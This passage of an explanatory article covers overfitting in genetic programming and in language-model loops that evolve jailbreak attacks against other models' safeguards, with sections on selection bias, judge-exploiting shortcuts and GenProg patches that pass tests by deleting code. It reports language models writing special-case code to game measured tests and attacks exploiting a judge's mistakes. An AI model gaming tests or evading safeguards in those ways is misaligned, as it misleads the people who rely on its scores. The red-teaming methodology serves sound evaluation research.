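# Overfitting in Genetic Programming and in Attacks Evolved by Language Models

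## Evolving programs against a fixed set of tests

Genetic programming is a way of writing computer programs by search. A computer keeps a population of programs, runs each one on a set of tests, and makes new programs out of those that score well. It repeats this until a program is good enough or time runs out. John Koza's 1992 book established the field. He and many later researchers have used the method to fit formulas to data, design circuits and repair software. They also repeatedly found that a program could do very well on the tests that guided the search and badly on anything else, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

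Researchers now run the same kind of search with a language model writing the new programs. Some use it to evolve attacks on other language models for red-teaming, which means testing a system's safeguards by trying to defeat them. A red-teaming benchmark is a list of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and an attack is a program that tries to get an answer anyway. Suppose a search scores its attacks on the same fifty requests a hundred times and ends with a success rate of 90%. The model's developer needs to know whether the safeguards are weak in general or the attacks work only on those fifty requests in that set-up.

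### Fitting a formula to ten points

Suppose the older method, genetic programming, is used to recover the formula x² + x + 1 from ten of its values, at x = −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. The search is given only the ten inputs and their correct outputs, and each input-output pair is called a fitness case. A program is an arithmetic expression made of x, constants and the four basic operations. Its score is the sum of its ten errors, so lower is better. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial page last updated in 2003, follows a run on this formula with a population of four. The tutorial measures error as the area between the program's curve and the formula's, but the steps are the same with ten points.

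The computer first generates four expressions at random. In the tutorial, these expressions and their total errors on the ten points are x + 1 (3.3), x² + 1 (5.0), the constant 2 (8.5) and x (13.3).

The computer then selects parents at random, with odds that favor the better scorers. A common method is the tournament, which draws a few programs and takes the best. Poor programs keep some chance of having offspring, which preserves variety in the population.

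Mutation replaces a random piece of one program with a new random piece. In the tutorial, it replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, which is 1, and the error drops from 8.5 to 5.0. Crossover moves a piece of one parent into another. One parent, x² + 1, is written as x · x + 1, and replacing its first x with the other parent, x + 1, gives (x + 1) · x + 1. This equals x² + x + 1, which has an error of zero, so the run stops after one generation, though real runs rarely finish so quickly.

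An error of zero on ten points does not guarantee the right formula, though. Suppose the right formula is x² + x + 1, and a longer one adds the product (x − 0.9)(x − 0.7)…(x + 0.9), with one bracket for each of the ten points. The longer formula also has zero error, because one of the brackets is zero at every fitness case. Between −1 and 1 the two formulas never differ by more than 0.07, but at x = 2 the right answer is 7 and the longer formula gives 662.

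Someone who only needs values between −1 and 1 could use the longer formula, so a definition of overfitting has to mention the intended use. Overfitting is improvement on the data used in the search that does not carry over to new data of the kind the user cares about. Published successes on such problems are often judged only on the fitness cases. In *Gene Expression Programming*, Ferreira (2001) used a close relative of genetic programming to fit a fourth-degree formula to ten chosen points, aiming to come within 0.01 of the correct value at each.

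### A language model in place of random mutation

Most random edits to a long program make it worse. A language model can instead read the program and its score, then write a new version that is at least likely to run. It can also read two programs and combine them, replacing crossover. Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this idea to mathematical problems. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it early on to attacks, using GPT-3.5 to evolve programs that alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it.

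Evolving attacks on a language model replaces the ten points with, say, 50 harmful requests, called goals. A harmful request has no single correct output to compare against, so the setup also needs a target model, which is the model under attack, and a judge, which is a model or rule that determines from the target's reply whether the attack succeeded.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind in *RedDarwin*, with 50 goals from the public list AdvBench, four target models and one judge. They kept a new program only if its average success rate beat that of its parents, or that of related programs if it had no parents. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses no population. Its coding agent edits one file, a fixed test program runs the result for five minutes, and the edit stays if the score went up. The agent in *Claudini* (2026) repeatedly reads the existing methods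 and their results, proposes and codes a new variant, submits it for evaluation, and inspects the outcome.

In the formula example, selection used one number per program, but these agents get far more information. Gautam and colleagues, for instance, give their agent the success rate of each technique, the results for each target, sample replies and the judges' reasons. This feedback helps the agent work out why an attack failed, but it also contains a lot of detail about the particular tests.

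The main score in these loops is the attack success rate. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, define it as an average over goals. For a list of n goals it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(T(A(g_i)),\, g_i\big)$$

where A is the attack program, gᵢ is a goal, T gives the target model's reply, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. With 50 goals, each success adds two percentage points. Some work counts attempts instead of goals, as Gautam and colleagues do.

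Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this number is best understood as an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds, under stated conditions, on a goal drawn from the full range of goals of interest. A result of 34 out of 50 therefore has a margin of error, like a poll of 50 people.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The development score is the score on the goals, models and judge that guided the search. The held-out score comes from goals, models or judges that had no part in the search or in choosing the winner. Many studies use a separate validation set to choose the winner. The generalization gap is the difference between the development and held-out scores.

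The winning candidate can score higher on the search's tests than on new ones even if the search has learned nothing about its tests. If 100 candidate attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and each is scored on 50 goals, the standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Most candidates will score between 43% and 57%, but the best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or close to 68%. On 50 new goals, the winner's expected score is 50% again. This inflation from choosing the best of many noisy scores is called selection bias.

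The table gives the winner's expected score for other numbers of goals and candidates, assuming every candidate's true rate is 50% and the scores are independent.

| Goals | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 72% | 81% |
| 50 | 57% | 63% | 68% |
| 200 | 54% | 56% | 59% |

The two fields search on very different scales, but the number of candidates matters less than one might expect. For a formula like Ferreira's, Koza's 1992 set-up had 500 programs, 51 generations and 20 fitness cases, according to the comparison in *Symbolic Regression Problem*. That is 25,500 programs in a run, and the 2003 tutorial describes populations in the thousands or millions. Language-model loops are much smaller. Guo and colleagues ran 20 generations of ten programs, *Claudini* reports about 100 experiments per run, Ma and colleagues evaluated 72 candidates and kept 65, and Gautam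 and colleagues gave each version of their agent 30 cycles in one comparison. Yet going from 100 candidates to 25,500 only moves the expected winner from 2.5 standard errors above the mean to about 4, so luck can still strongly affect the result of a small search on a small set of goals.

The 68% is too high for a real loop in one respect, because it assumes that candidates' scores are independent. Real candidates all face the same 50 goals, some of which are easy for nearly every attack and some nearly impossible. If every candidate succeeded on the same 25 goals and failed on the other 25, all 100 would score exactly 50%, and picking the best would inflate nothing. A program that differs from its parent by a few lines will also mostly succeed and fail on the same goals as its parent. Errors that all candidates share shift every score equally, so they don't affect which candidate wins. If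 the correlation between two candidates' errors is ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the 18 points become about 12, and at ρ = 0.8 they become 8.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this for a related problem in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving school mathematics problems. Error specific to each candidate made up roughly 44 to 60% of the error variance in its measured gain. With the same split, the best of the 100 attacks would show about 62 to 64% instead of 68%, though attacks may behave differently from instructions.

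Real candidates also differ in quality, so a winner is usually partly better and partly lucky. Suppose the true success rates of the 100 attacks have a standard deviation of 7 points around 50%, the same size as the noise, and the errors are again independent. The best score will then be around 75%, and the winner's true rate around 62 or 63%. Its success rate will drop by around 12 or 13 points on new goals, but it will still beat the average attack by about the same amount. Hu and Tang found that, with 16 test items, the winner's real lead over the average of its generation was only 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

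A loop repeatedly chooses among candidates using the same tests and builds each new program on the last winner. Hu and Tang checked the final programs of their loops on 600 items that the search had not used. The development score was 13 to 20 points too high when the search used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

In theory, overfitting to the tests can get much worse. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, analyzes a loop that receives only one bit per round, which indicates whether the new program beat the old one. After k rounds on N tests, the score can exceed the true value by an amount of order √(k/N), provided the programs can recognize individual tests and behave differently on them. Choosing among K programs written in advance inflates the score by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K. At 100 rounds and 50 tests, Gallego's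 bound rules out very little. The bound describes a worst case, and ordinary loops should stay well below it, but it does distinguish luck, which needs only noisy scores and a choice, from fitting, which needs a search that uses what earlier rounds revealed about the tests.

### What an attack can be fitted to

Such a loop tests its attacks with one list of goals, one or a few target models, one judging method and one test protocol, and the attacks can overfit to any of these. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method similarly, as a process that takes a system, a set of prompts and a judge and constructs attacks from them under given conditions.

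Goals are the nearest equivalent of fitness cases. If 20 of the 50 goals concern computer break-ins, a change that helps only with that subject can raise the score by up to 40 points. In the extreme case, a program contains special code for individual tests. Gallego saw language models write such code when optimizing programs for graphics chips, although nobody had asked them to game the tests. One model added a fast path for the only value of a setting that the tests used. The program scored 8.14 times as high as the starting version on the measured tests, but only 0.90 times as high on a held-out test. Across the study, 16 of 53 improvements failed to carry over. Two of these failures were not due to overfitting, because the hardware was already near its limit on the held-out test and no program could have shown a gain there.

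Target models differ in their training and in what they refuse, and an attack may depend on a quirk of one of them. Ma and colleagues average over four targets, which makes it harder for an attack to be selected because of a single quirk. All four are still development models, so the direct check is to test the attack on a model that was not used in the search. A lower score on that model may mean that the attack was overfitted or that the new model is harder to attack. Comparison with a reference attack, meaning one not evolved on the development data, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the evolved attack falls from 80% to 60% on the new model and the reference attack falls from 40% to 30%, at least some of the drop probably occurs because the new model is harder to attack. The same comparison works for new goals.

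A search rewards whatever the judge counts as success, including the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the judge from the criteria it stands in for. If a judge tends to mistake long replies on the right subject for harmful ones, attacks that draw out long, harmless replies on that subject will score well. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called a shortcut, or reward hacking. Testing on new goals and new target models will not expose it if the same judge scores the results. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) scores one attacker with two judges, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4.1, to rule out "evaluator overfitting". Two language models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people who have read the replies.

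The test protocol covers everything else that the search holds fixed: random seeds, time or query budgets, the number of tries per goal, and the starting points. These choices can change a score a lot. For example, an attack that succeeds on 10% of tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

The image attacks evolved by Guo and colleagues show how a query budget can shape what evolves. Their search scored each program on eight images, with at most 8,000 queries to the classifier. They then tested the final program on 1,000 images and counted a success when the change to the image stayed below a standard size. The success rate was 0% after 2,500 queries, 0.5% after 5,000 and 80.3% after 10,000. An older hand-designed attack, the Boundary Attack, reached 14.7%, 26.2% and 65.5% at the same budgets. Guo and colleagues suggest that the evolved program gives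 up early progress for better results late in the attack, particularly beyond the 8,000 queries used in development. Some of the reversal comes from the choice of measure. The search had minimized the average size of the change, and on that measure the evolved program was ahead at all three budgets.

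## Genetic programming for regression and classification

Much of what researchers know about overfitting in genetic programming comes from regression and classification, where a program predicts a number or a category. These problems involve no target model or judge, so a search can overfit to little besides the fitness cases. Researchers can also hold back some of the data and measure how much worse the program does on it.

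### From one data set to three

*An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (Gonçalves, 2016) reports that most of the problems in Koza's 1992 book had no separate unseen data. Ten years later, Eiben and Jelasity found that researchers in evolutionary computation still rarely reported results on unseen data. Early machine learning researchers also tended not to report them, but their models were simple and unlikely to overfit, whereas genetic programming allowed large, flexible programs from the start. Some later papers used a test set but drew its points at random from the same range as the training points and did not remove repeats, so the test included cases already used in training.

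A test set reveals overfitting but does not prevent it, so the data is usually split three ways. The training set supplies the scores that guide the search, the validation set is used to decide which program to return or when to stop, and the test set gives the final estimate. The final program must be chosen on separate data because of selection bias. *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems* (Igel, 2013) lists overfitting in the final selection as a separate way for an evolved learner to lose performance on new data. However, the validation cases are taken from the training set, which leaves the search with less data to learn from.

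In 2006, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, measured whether this trade is worth making. They evolved programs that sort cases into two classes, using six public datasets with between 351 and 4,601 cases each. A run had 1,000 programs and lasted 100 generations. They cut each dataset into ten parts, held out each part in turn as the test set, and repeated every search ten times, which gave 100 runs per dataset for each of four set-ups:

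- In the baseline, the search scored programs on all the training data and returned the one with the lowest training error.
- With validation, the search scored programs on 67% of the training data. In each generation it took the programs that offered the best trade-offs between error and size, ran only those on the other 33%, and finally returned the one with the lowest validation error.
- With parsimony pressure, which is a preference for smaller programs, the search used all the training data, and the smaller of two programs won whenever their errors were exactly equal.
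- The last set-up combined validation and parsimony pressure.

The table gives the average error of the returned programs, in percent.

| Dataset | Training error, baseline | Test error, baseline | Test error, validation | Test error, parsimony | Test error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Contraceptive choice | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 32.1 |
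| German credit | 22.7 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| Radar signals | 4.1 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Diabetes | 19.9 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Spam | 12.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The baseline clearly overfits on most of these datasets, but neither remedy changed the test error much. The largest change in the table was a 1.3-point increase on contraceptive choice. But the programs did get smaller. With both remedies, the average program shrank from 175 nodes to 55 on the credit data and from 83 to 6.5 on the cancer data (a node is one operation, variable or constant). Computation fell by about half on the credit data and by more on the cancer data. Test errors also varied less from run to run on four of the six datasets.

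The generalization gap also shrank, from 6.4 points in the baseline to 3.3 with both remedies on the radar data, and from 5.3 to 1.6 on the diabetes data. It shrank because the training error rose, from 4.1% to 7.7% on the radar data, while the test error stayed about the same. So a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better program or a better evolved attack. For example, an attack that scores 60% in development and 50% on new goals is weaker than one that scores 80% and 60%, even though its gap is smaller.

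The validation error of the returned programs underestimated their test error. With both remedies, the validation error was 26.7% and the test error 29.6% on the credit data, and 7.5% and 11.0% on the radar data. Gagné and colleagues suspect that their search still tried too many programs on the validation set in each generation, so that some did well there "by chance", which is again selection bias, but on the set meant to guard against overfitting.

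### Why program size is a poor warning sign

Programs in a long run tend to keep growing after their scores stop improving, which is called bloat. Padding that doesn't affect the score can cause this. For example, the term (x − x) · B is always zero, so adding it to the formula x² + x + 1 leaves the score unchanged, whatever expression B is. If crossover or mutation then changes only B, the offspring scores the same as its parent. A random change to a compact program, which has no padding, will probably lower its score. Padded programs therefore have more offspring that keep their parents' scores, and the padding spreads.

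Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, list this explanation among five and say there is no consensus on which is right. Another is that many more long programs than short ones have a given behavior, so once the search stops finding better programs, it drifts toward longer ones with the same score.

Koza's own remedies were a limit on program size and depth, and parsimony pressure in the form of a penalty. The penalty replaces the score f(k) of program k, where higher is better, with

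$$f_{\text{sel}}(k) = f(k) - c\,s(k)$$

where s(k) is the program's size and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one program gets 90% of the cases right with 20 nodes, and another gets 92% right with 60 nodes. With c = 0.001 their adjusted scores are 0.88 and 0.86, so the smaller program wins. With c = 0.0001 they are 0.898 and 0.914, and the larger one wins. A value of c that is too low does nothing, and one that is too high produces tiny, inaccurate programs. The right value depends on the problem. The tie-breaking rule that Gagné and colleagues used needs no such constant.

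Many researchers expected that preventing bloat would also prevent overfitting, because a longer program can encode more details of individual fitness cases. The formula in the previous section, for example, had one bracket for each of its ten points. The idea also fits the general preference for the simplest explanation of the data.

The experiments that Gonçalves reviews do not consistently support this. Becker and Seshadri evolved stock-trading rules on prices from 1960 to 1990, and a penalty for complexity improved the results on prices from 1991 to 2002. In Cavaretta and Chellapilla's work on credit applications, a size penalty produced much smaller programs but about the same error on new data. Mahler and colleagues randomly gave some of the larger-than-average programs a score of zero. At its two strongest settings, this method made results on unseen data worse in one experiment and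 better in another. Da Costa and Landry instead counted any answer within a narrow band around the correct value as right. Their error on new data was lowest with a band of 1%, and bands up to that width also produced the largest programs.

*Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming* (Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, 2010) cites recent work in which removing bloat did not necessarily remove overfitting, or vice versa. One can occur without the other because performance on new data depends on how a program's output behaves between and beyond the fitness cases, and the program's length is a poor guide to that. Suppose every fitness case has a whole number as its input and 1 as its correct output. The formula cos(2πx) is very short and has zero error on all of them, yet it gives −1 halfway between two whole numbers. The sum x + x + x + x + x + x is longer, but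 its graph is a straight line.

Small programs did generalize better in some experiments. Gonçalves suggests that another possible reason is that there are far fewer small programs than large ones, so a search restricted to small ones may explore its space more thoroughly.

### Measuring overfitting during a run

If size is a poor guide, one can instead follow the error on held-out data as the run goes on. The simplest measure is the gap between training and test error in each generation, but a gap can grow while the programs are still getting better on new data. Vanneschi and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this. As Dabhi and Chaudhary describe it, there are three rules:

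1. If the current program does better on the test data than on the training data, overfitting is zero.
2. If its test result is better than the best test result so far, overfitting is also zero.
3. Otherwise, overfitting is the current gap minus the gap at the point where the test result was best.

The following made-up run shows how the rules work. Each row describes the program with the lowest training error in that generation.

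| Generation | Training error | Test error | Gap | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 28 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 17 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 50 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 21 | 15 | 3 |

The first rule applies at generation 0, and the second applies at generations 10 and 20. At generation 30 the test error is above its best value of 21, so overfitting is the current gap of 9 minus the earlier gap of 4, which is 5. At generation 50 the gap is 12, but overfitting returns to zero because this program has the lowest test error so far.

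Generations 40 and 60 have the same gap but very different overfitting. Under the third rule, overfitting equals the rise in test error since the best point plus the fall in training error since then. This is 4 + 7 = 11 at generation 40 and 1 + 2 = 3 at generation 60. The measure therefore rises when training error falls, even if test error stays the same.

Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that the result depends on how one splits the data. Anyone who uses the test error to decide when to stop is using the test set as a validation set, and needs fresh data for the final estimate.

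Stopping early is still an obvious use for such a curve. In 2005, Foreman and Evett proposed ending the search once performance on a validation set starts to diverge from training performance. If the test column above were validation data, a rule like this might stop the run at generation 30 or 40 and miss the better program at generation 50. Robilliard and Fonlupt's 2001 method, backwarding, avoids this problem by continuing the run to the end while saving the program with the best validation result so far, then returning the saved program. In the example, it would return the program from generation 50. On three test functions, backwarding gave lower test errors and smaller programs than standard genetic programming.

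Backwarding takes extra computing time, and both methods need data set aside for validation. Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Unsure When to Stop?*, looked for a stopping rule that needs no validation set. Their search keeps one program and makes 100 variants of it in each generation. One of their rules stops the run when the share of variants that improve the training error drops below a threshold, normally 25%. They reason that once improvements become hard to find, those that remain probably exploit peculiarities of the training data.

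They tried the rule on three datasets about drug molecules. On the lethal-dose dataset, the search stopped after a median of 81 generations with a threshold of 25%, and after about 260 with a threshold of 15%. The longer search had a 28% lower median training error but an 8% higher error on unseen data. On the dataset for how strongly a drug binds to proteins in the blood, the longer search cut the training error from 18.4 to 8.3, while the error on unseen data stayed at about 31.5. The results show that the rule moves part of the problem into the choice of threshold, at least for this form of genetic programming.

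### Changing the fitness cases in every generation

The random sampling technique changes what the search rewards, whereas all the methods described so far let the search overfit and then try to limit the effects. At the start of each generation, the computer draws a new random subset of the training cases and scores every program on that subset only. Some other methods also change the tests, but they do so by evolving harder ones alongside the programs.

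Gathercole and Ross used the idea in 1994 to save time, scoring programs on 10 to 15% of the data. Liu and Khoshgoftaar applied it to overfitting in 2004, using half of the data in each generation. They evolved programs to predict which parts of a large telecommunications system were likely to contain faults, and tested them on later releases of the software. They called a program overfitted if its test error exceeded its training error by a margin of more than 5%. On one release, 12 of 15 programs were overfitted without sampling and none with it. On another, 13 were overfitted without sampling and 4 with it. On a third, no program was overfitted with or without sampling.

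Gonçalves tested the technique on the same three kinds of drug data, including its extreme form, which uses a single fitness case per generation. He also tried subsets of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% of the training data. The datasets have few molecules and many attributes. The one for protein binding has 131 molecules with 627 attributes each, and half of the molecules served as training data. Each run evolved a population of 500 programs for 200 generations, and he ran each setting 30 times.

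Using more data per generation lowered the training error. But with subsets of 50% or more, as with standard genetic programming, the error on unseen data eventually rose while the training error kept falling. With a single case or 5% of the cases, the two errors fell together and the gap between them stayed roughly stable. These two settings beat standard genetic programming on unseen data in the protein-binding and lethal-dose datasets. On the third dataset, which concerns how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream, only the 5% setting was significantly better. The resulting programs were also much smaller, although nothing in the method penalized size.

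This may work because code that gives the right answer for only one molecule is rarely rewarded. In the protein-binding runs, such code would raise a program's score in all 200 generations of standard genetic programming. With one random case per generation out of about 65, its molecule comes up only about three times per run. In the other generations, crossover and mutation can break the code without lowering the score. Code that captures something true of most molecules helps in nearly every generation, so it is far more likely to survive.

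The same reasoning explains why large subsets don't help much. If each subset contains 95% of the cases, the memorized molecule is present in 19 out of 20 generations on average, so memorizing it still earns almost the full reward. With 50%, the molecule is still present in half the generations.

### A comparison in which the remedies failed

These results come from three similar datasets. Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) compared nine methods on a broader set of six datasets in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* and reached a different conclusion. Four datasets were artificial. Three of these were classification problems with two variables, in which the classes form shapes such as spirals or one cluster inside another, and the fourth was Sphere, a regression problem with 30 variables and added noise. The other two datasets were real, one recording the areas burned in forest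 fires and the other breast cancer diagnoses. They ran each method 96 times on each dataset, with 500 programs and 200 generations per run, and kept 30% of the data for testing only.

Žegklitz and Pošík distinguish two uses of the training data: scoring programs during the search and picking the final program. Standard genetic programming uses all the training data for both. Backwarding scores programs on one half and picks the final program on the other. The random sampling technique scores programs on a single case that changes during the search, then picks the final program by its error on the whole training set. Žegklitz and Pošík also added their own version, which draws a subset of random size in each generation and uses half of the cases on average. The table gives the median test error for these four methods, measured for classification problems as the share of wrong answers.

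| Dataset | Standard | Backwarding | Single case | Random-size subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| Cluster in cluster | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.319 | 0.099 |
| Half-kernel | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Sphere | 5.14 | 5.13 | 5.25 | 5.13 |
| Forest fires | 2.13 | 2.72 | 6.98 | 6.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.310 | 0.193 |

Standard genetic programming was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all six datasets. The single-case method was significantly worse on five of them. On the sixth, the two-spirals dataset, no method learned much.

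Three of the nine methods were versions of random sampling that picked the final program using separate validation data. Using validation data made a significant difference in only one of 18 comparisons, for random-size subsets on the forest fires data, where the median error fell from 6.4 to 4.8. Žegklitz and Pošík suggest that a validation set may reduce overfitting but also takes away information that the search needs. They tried only an even split between training and validation data, so a smaller validation set might have done better.

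The training errors help explain the failures. On the cluster problem, standard genetic programming had a median error of 5.4% on the training data and 5.5% on the test data, so there was no overfitting to remove and a remedy could only do harm. The single-case method had a training error of 31% on the same problem, which means it had failed to learn the pattern. At one case per generation, its 200 generations covered fewer than a quarter of the 868 training cases. A single yes-or-no case also gives very little information for selection, since it only separates the programs that got it right from those that got it wrong.

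The programs were also small, with a median of 5 to 12 nodes for the standard method, and these datasets have hundreds or thousands of cases and at most 30 variables. The drug data have several hundred variables and as few as 65 training cases, which makes accidental patterns much more likely. Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that the value of random sampling depends on the data. An attack loop with 50 goals and a long, flexible program probably resembles the drug data more than the cluster problem, but we would need to confirm this with its held-out score before expecting a remedy to help.

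Medians also don't show when a few runs go badly wrong. On Sphere, the standard method and backwarding have nearly the same median, but the standard method's average test error was 5.8 with a standard deviation of 6.1, compared with 5.1 and 0.4 for backwarding. A few of the standard runs evidently returned programs that were very wrong on new data, and the separate check on validation data seems to have caught such programs. Gagné and colleagues saw a similar reduction in spread on four of their datasets. On the forest fires data, however, backwarding had the larger spread.

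### Controlling behavior instead of size

Since a short formula can still produce erratic output, some researchers have tried to penalize erratic output directly. They call this functional complexity, to distinguish it from program size. In 2009, Vladislavleva and colleagues measured it by the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate a program's output. According to Gonçalves's review, a search that minimized error and this degree had lower test errors on all nine of their problems than one that minimized error and size, but they did not compare either search with standard genetic programming.

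Other measures have done less well. One adds up the changes in slope along the program's output, so a curve with many bends gets a high value. *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) compared this measure with one based on a mathematical notion of regularity. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, though the second might be useful in extreme cases. Such a measure can fail because the true relationship may itself have many bends.

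*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a more recent idea, taken from neural network research, which is to measure how fragile a program's accuracy is. The method uses genetic programming to build new features from the original variables, then fits a linear model to them. To estimate this fragility, called sharpness, it adds random noise to the result of every part of the program, in proportion to the result's size, and measures how much the squared error grows. It does this ten times, takes the largest increase for each training case, and averages over the cases. The search minimizes both error and sharpness.

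They illustrate the point with two sets of features for a diabetes dataset. One set contains all sums of three variables and the other all products, so the number and size of the features are the same. The products fit the training data better than the sums but the test data worse. Measures of size are the same for both sets, but the error of the model built on products is much more sensitive to noise.

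The main experiment used 58 real datasets, with 30 runs on each and usually only 100 training cases. On test data, the sharpness method was significantly better than standard genetic programming on 36 datasets and worse on 6. Against a search that minimized error and program size, it was better on 32 and worse on 3, although its programs were larger on 41. It took about three times as long to train as either of the other methods.

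Minimizing size also did fairly well in this experiment, beating standard genetic programming on 24 datasets and losing on 8. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because they chose the final program with the best balance of error and size. Earlier work had often returned the program with the lowest training error, whatever its size.

The standard version in this comparison scored each set of features by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training case from a linear model fitted to all the others. This protects the linear model from overfitting, but the search still chose its features by that same score for 100 generations. The standard version ended with a better training result than the sharpness method on 54 of the 58 datasets, and on some of them its test results got worse during the run.

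## Automatic bug repairs that pass the tests but are wrong

Most large software projects have a test suite, small checks that run the software on known inputs. Programmers write these tests to catch their own mistakes. By 2009, researchers were using these tests as fitness cases for GenProg, a genetic programming system that tries to repair bugs in C programs automatically. In program repair, unlike in regression, a search can also exploit the code that decides whether a program has passed.

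GenProg starts from a program that fails at least one of its tests. The failing tests show the bug, and the passing ones show what the program must keep doing. Each member of the population is a patch, a list of edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. GenProg never writes a new statement, on the theory that the program already contains the code needed for the repair. It makes most of its edits where the bug is likely to be, giving statements that run only in failing tests ten times the weight of statements that run in both failing and passing tests.

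GenProg scores a patch by the number of tests the patched program passes, counting the originally failing tests double. To save time, it uses a fresh random 10% of the other tests for each evaluation and runs the full suite only on the patches that do best. The search stops when a patch passes every test.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The programs included the programming languages PHP and Python and the image library libtiff. Each search had a population of 40 and ran for at most ten generations. GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs, at an average computing cost of $7.32 each.

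Le Goues and colleagues closely compared two of the patches with the programmers' own fixes, but they did not inspect all 318 distinct patches and left a study of patch quality for later. The figure of 55 was therefore only a development score.

### Two correct repairs out of 55

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied all 414 patches in GenProg's published results and ran the tests again, this time comparing the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They checked by hand whether each patch that passed fixed its bug. For every wrong patch, they produced a test that exposed the mistake.

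| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Pass all the tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the reported repairs gave wrong output on at least one of the tests, but were accepted because the software that ran the tests often didn't check the output. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, so a patched program could produce the wrong image and still pass. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, where zero means it reported no error. GenProg accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output on at least one test.

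The script that runs the PHP tests is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it using the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to catch it. GenProg also read only part of the script's status code, and that part is zero when the script crashes, so a patch that crashed the script counted as a success. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches passed all the tests.

Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block of code, or to making the program return or exit early. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. One of the two bugs that GenProg fixed correctly was in Python's handling of two-digit years, and the developers had also fixed it by removing the same code. Usually, though, the patch removed or damaged a feature that the tests barely used.

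Qi and colleagues also built a much simpler system, Kali, that can only remove functionality. It tries a few hundred to about 1,700 such changes per bug in a fixed order, with no evolution. GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than Kali on the benchmark's 105 bugs. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

### A patch that removed a security check

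One of the libtiff bugs shows how a harmful patch can pass every test. The library had a check for integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space and the program continues with a wrong value. The check was faulty and sometimes reported an overflow when none had occurred, which caused one test to fail.

The right repair is to correct the condition so that the check detects only real overflows. GenProg's patches removed the check instead. The failing test then passed because nothing reported an overflow anymore, and the other tests still passed because none of them contained an input that should have triggered the check. But removing the check brought back a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run their own code.

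The scoring made such patches easier to find than better ones. Most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others. A patch halfway to the right repair would usually score no higher than no patch at all, so the search had to find a complete solution by chance. One random edit in three is a deletion, and a single deletion was often enough to pass all the tests.

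Qi and colleagues then corrected the test software, added their new tests and repeated the searches that had produced wrong patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added a test for each of these two bugs, GenProg found no patches, correct or wrong. It may have been unable to build the correct ones. Another repair system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could build only 3 of those patches.

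### Scoring patches on a second test suite

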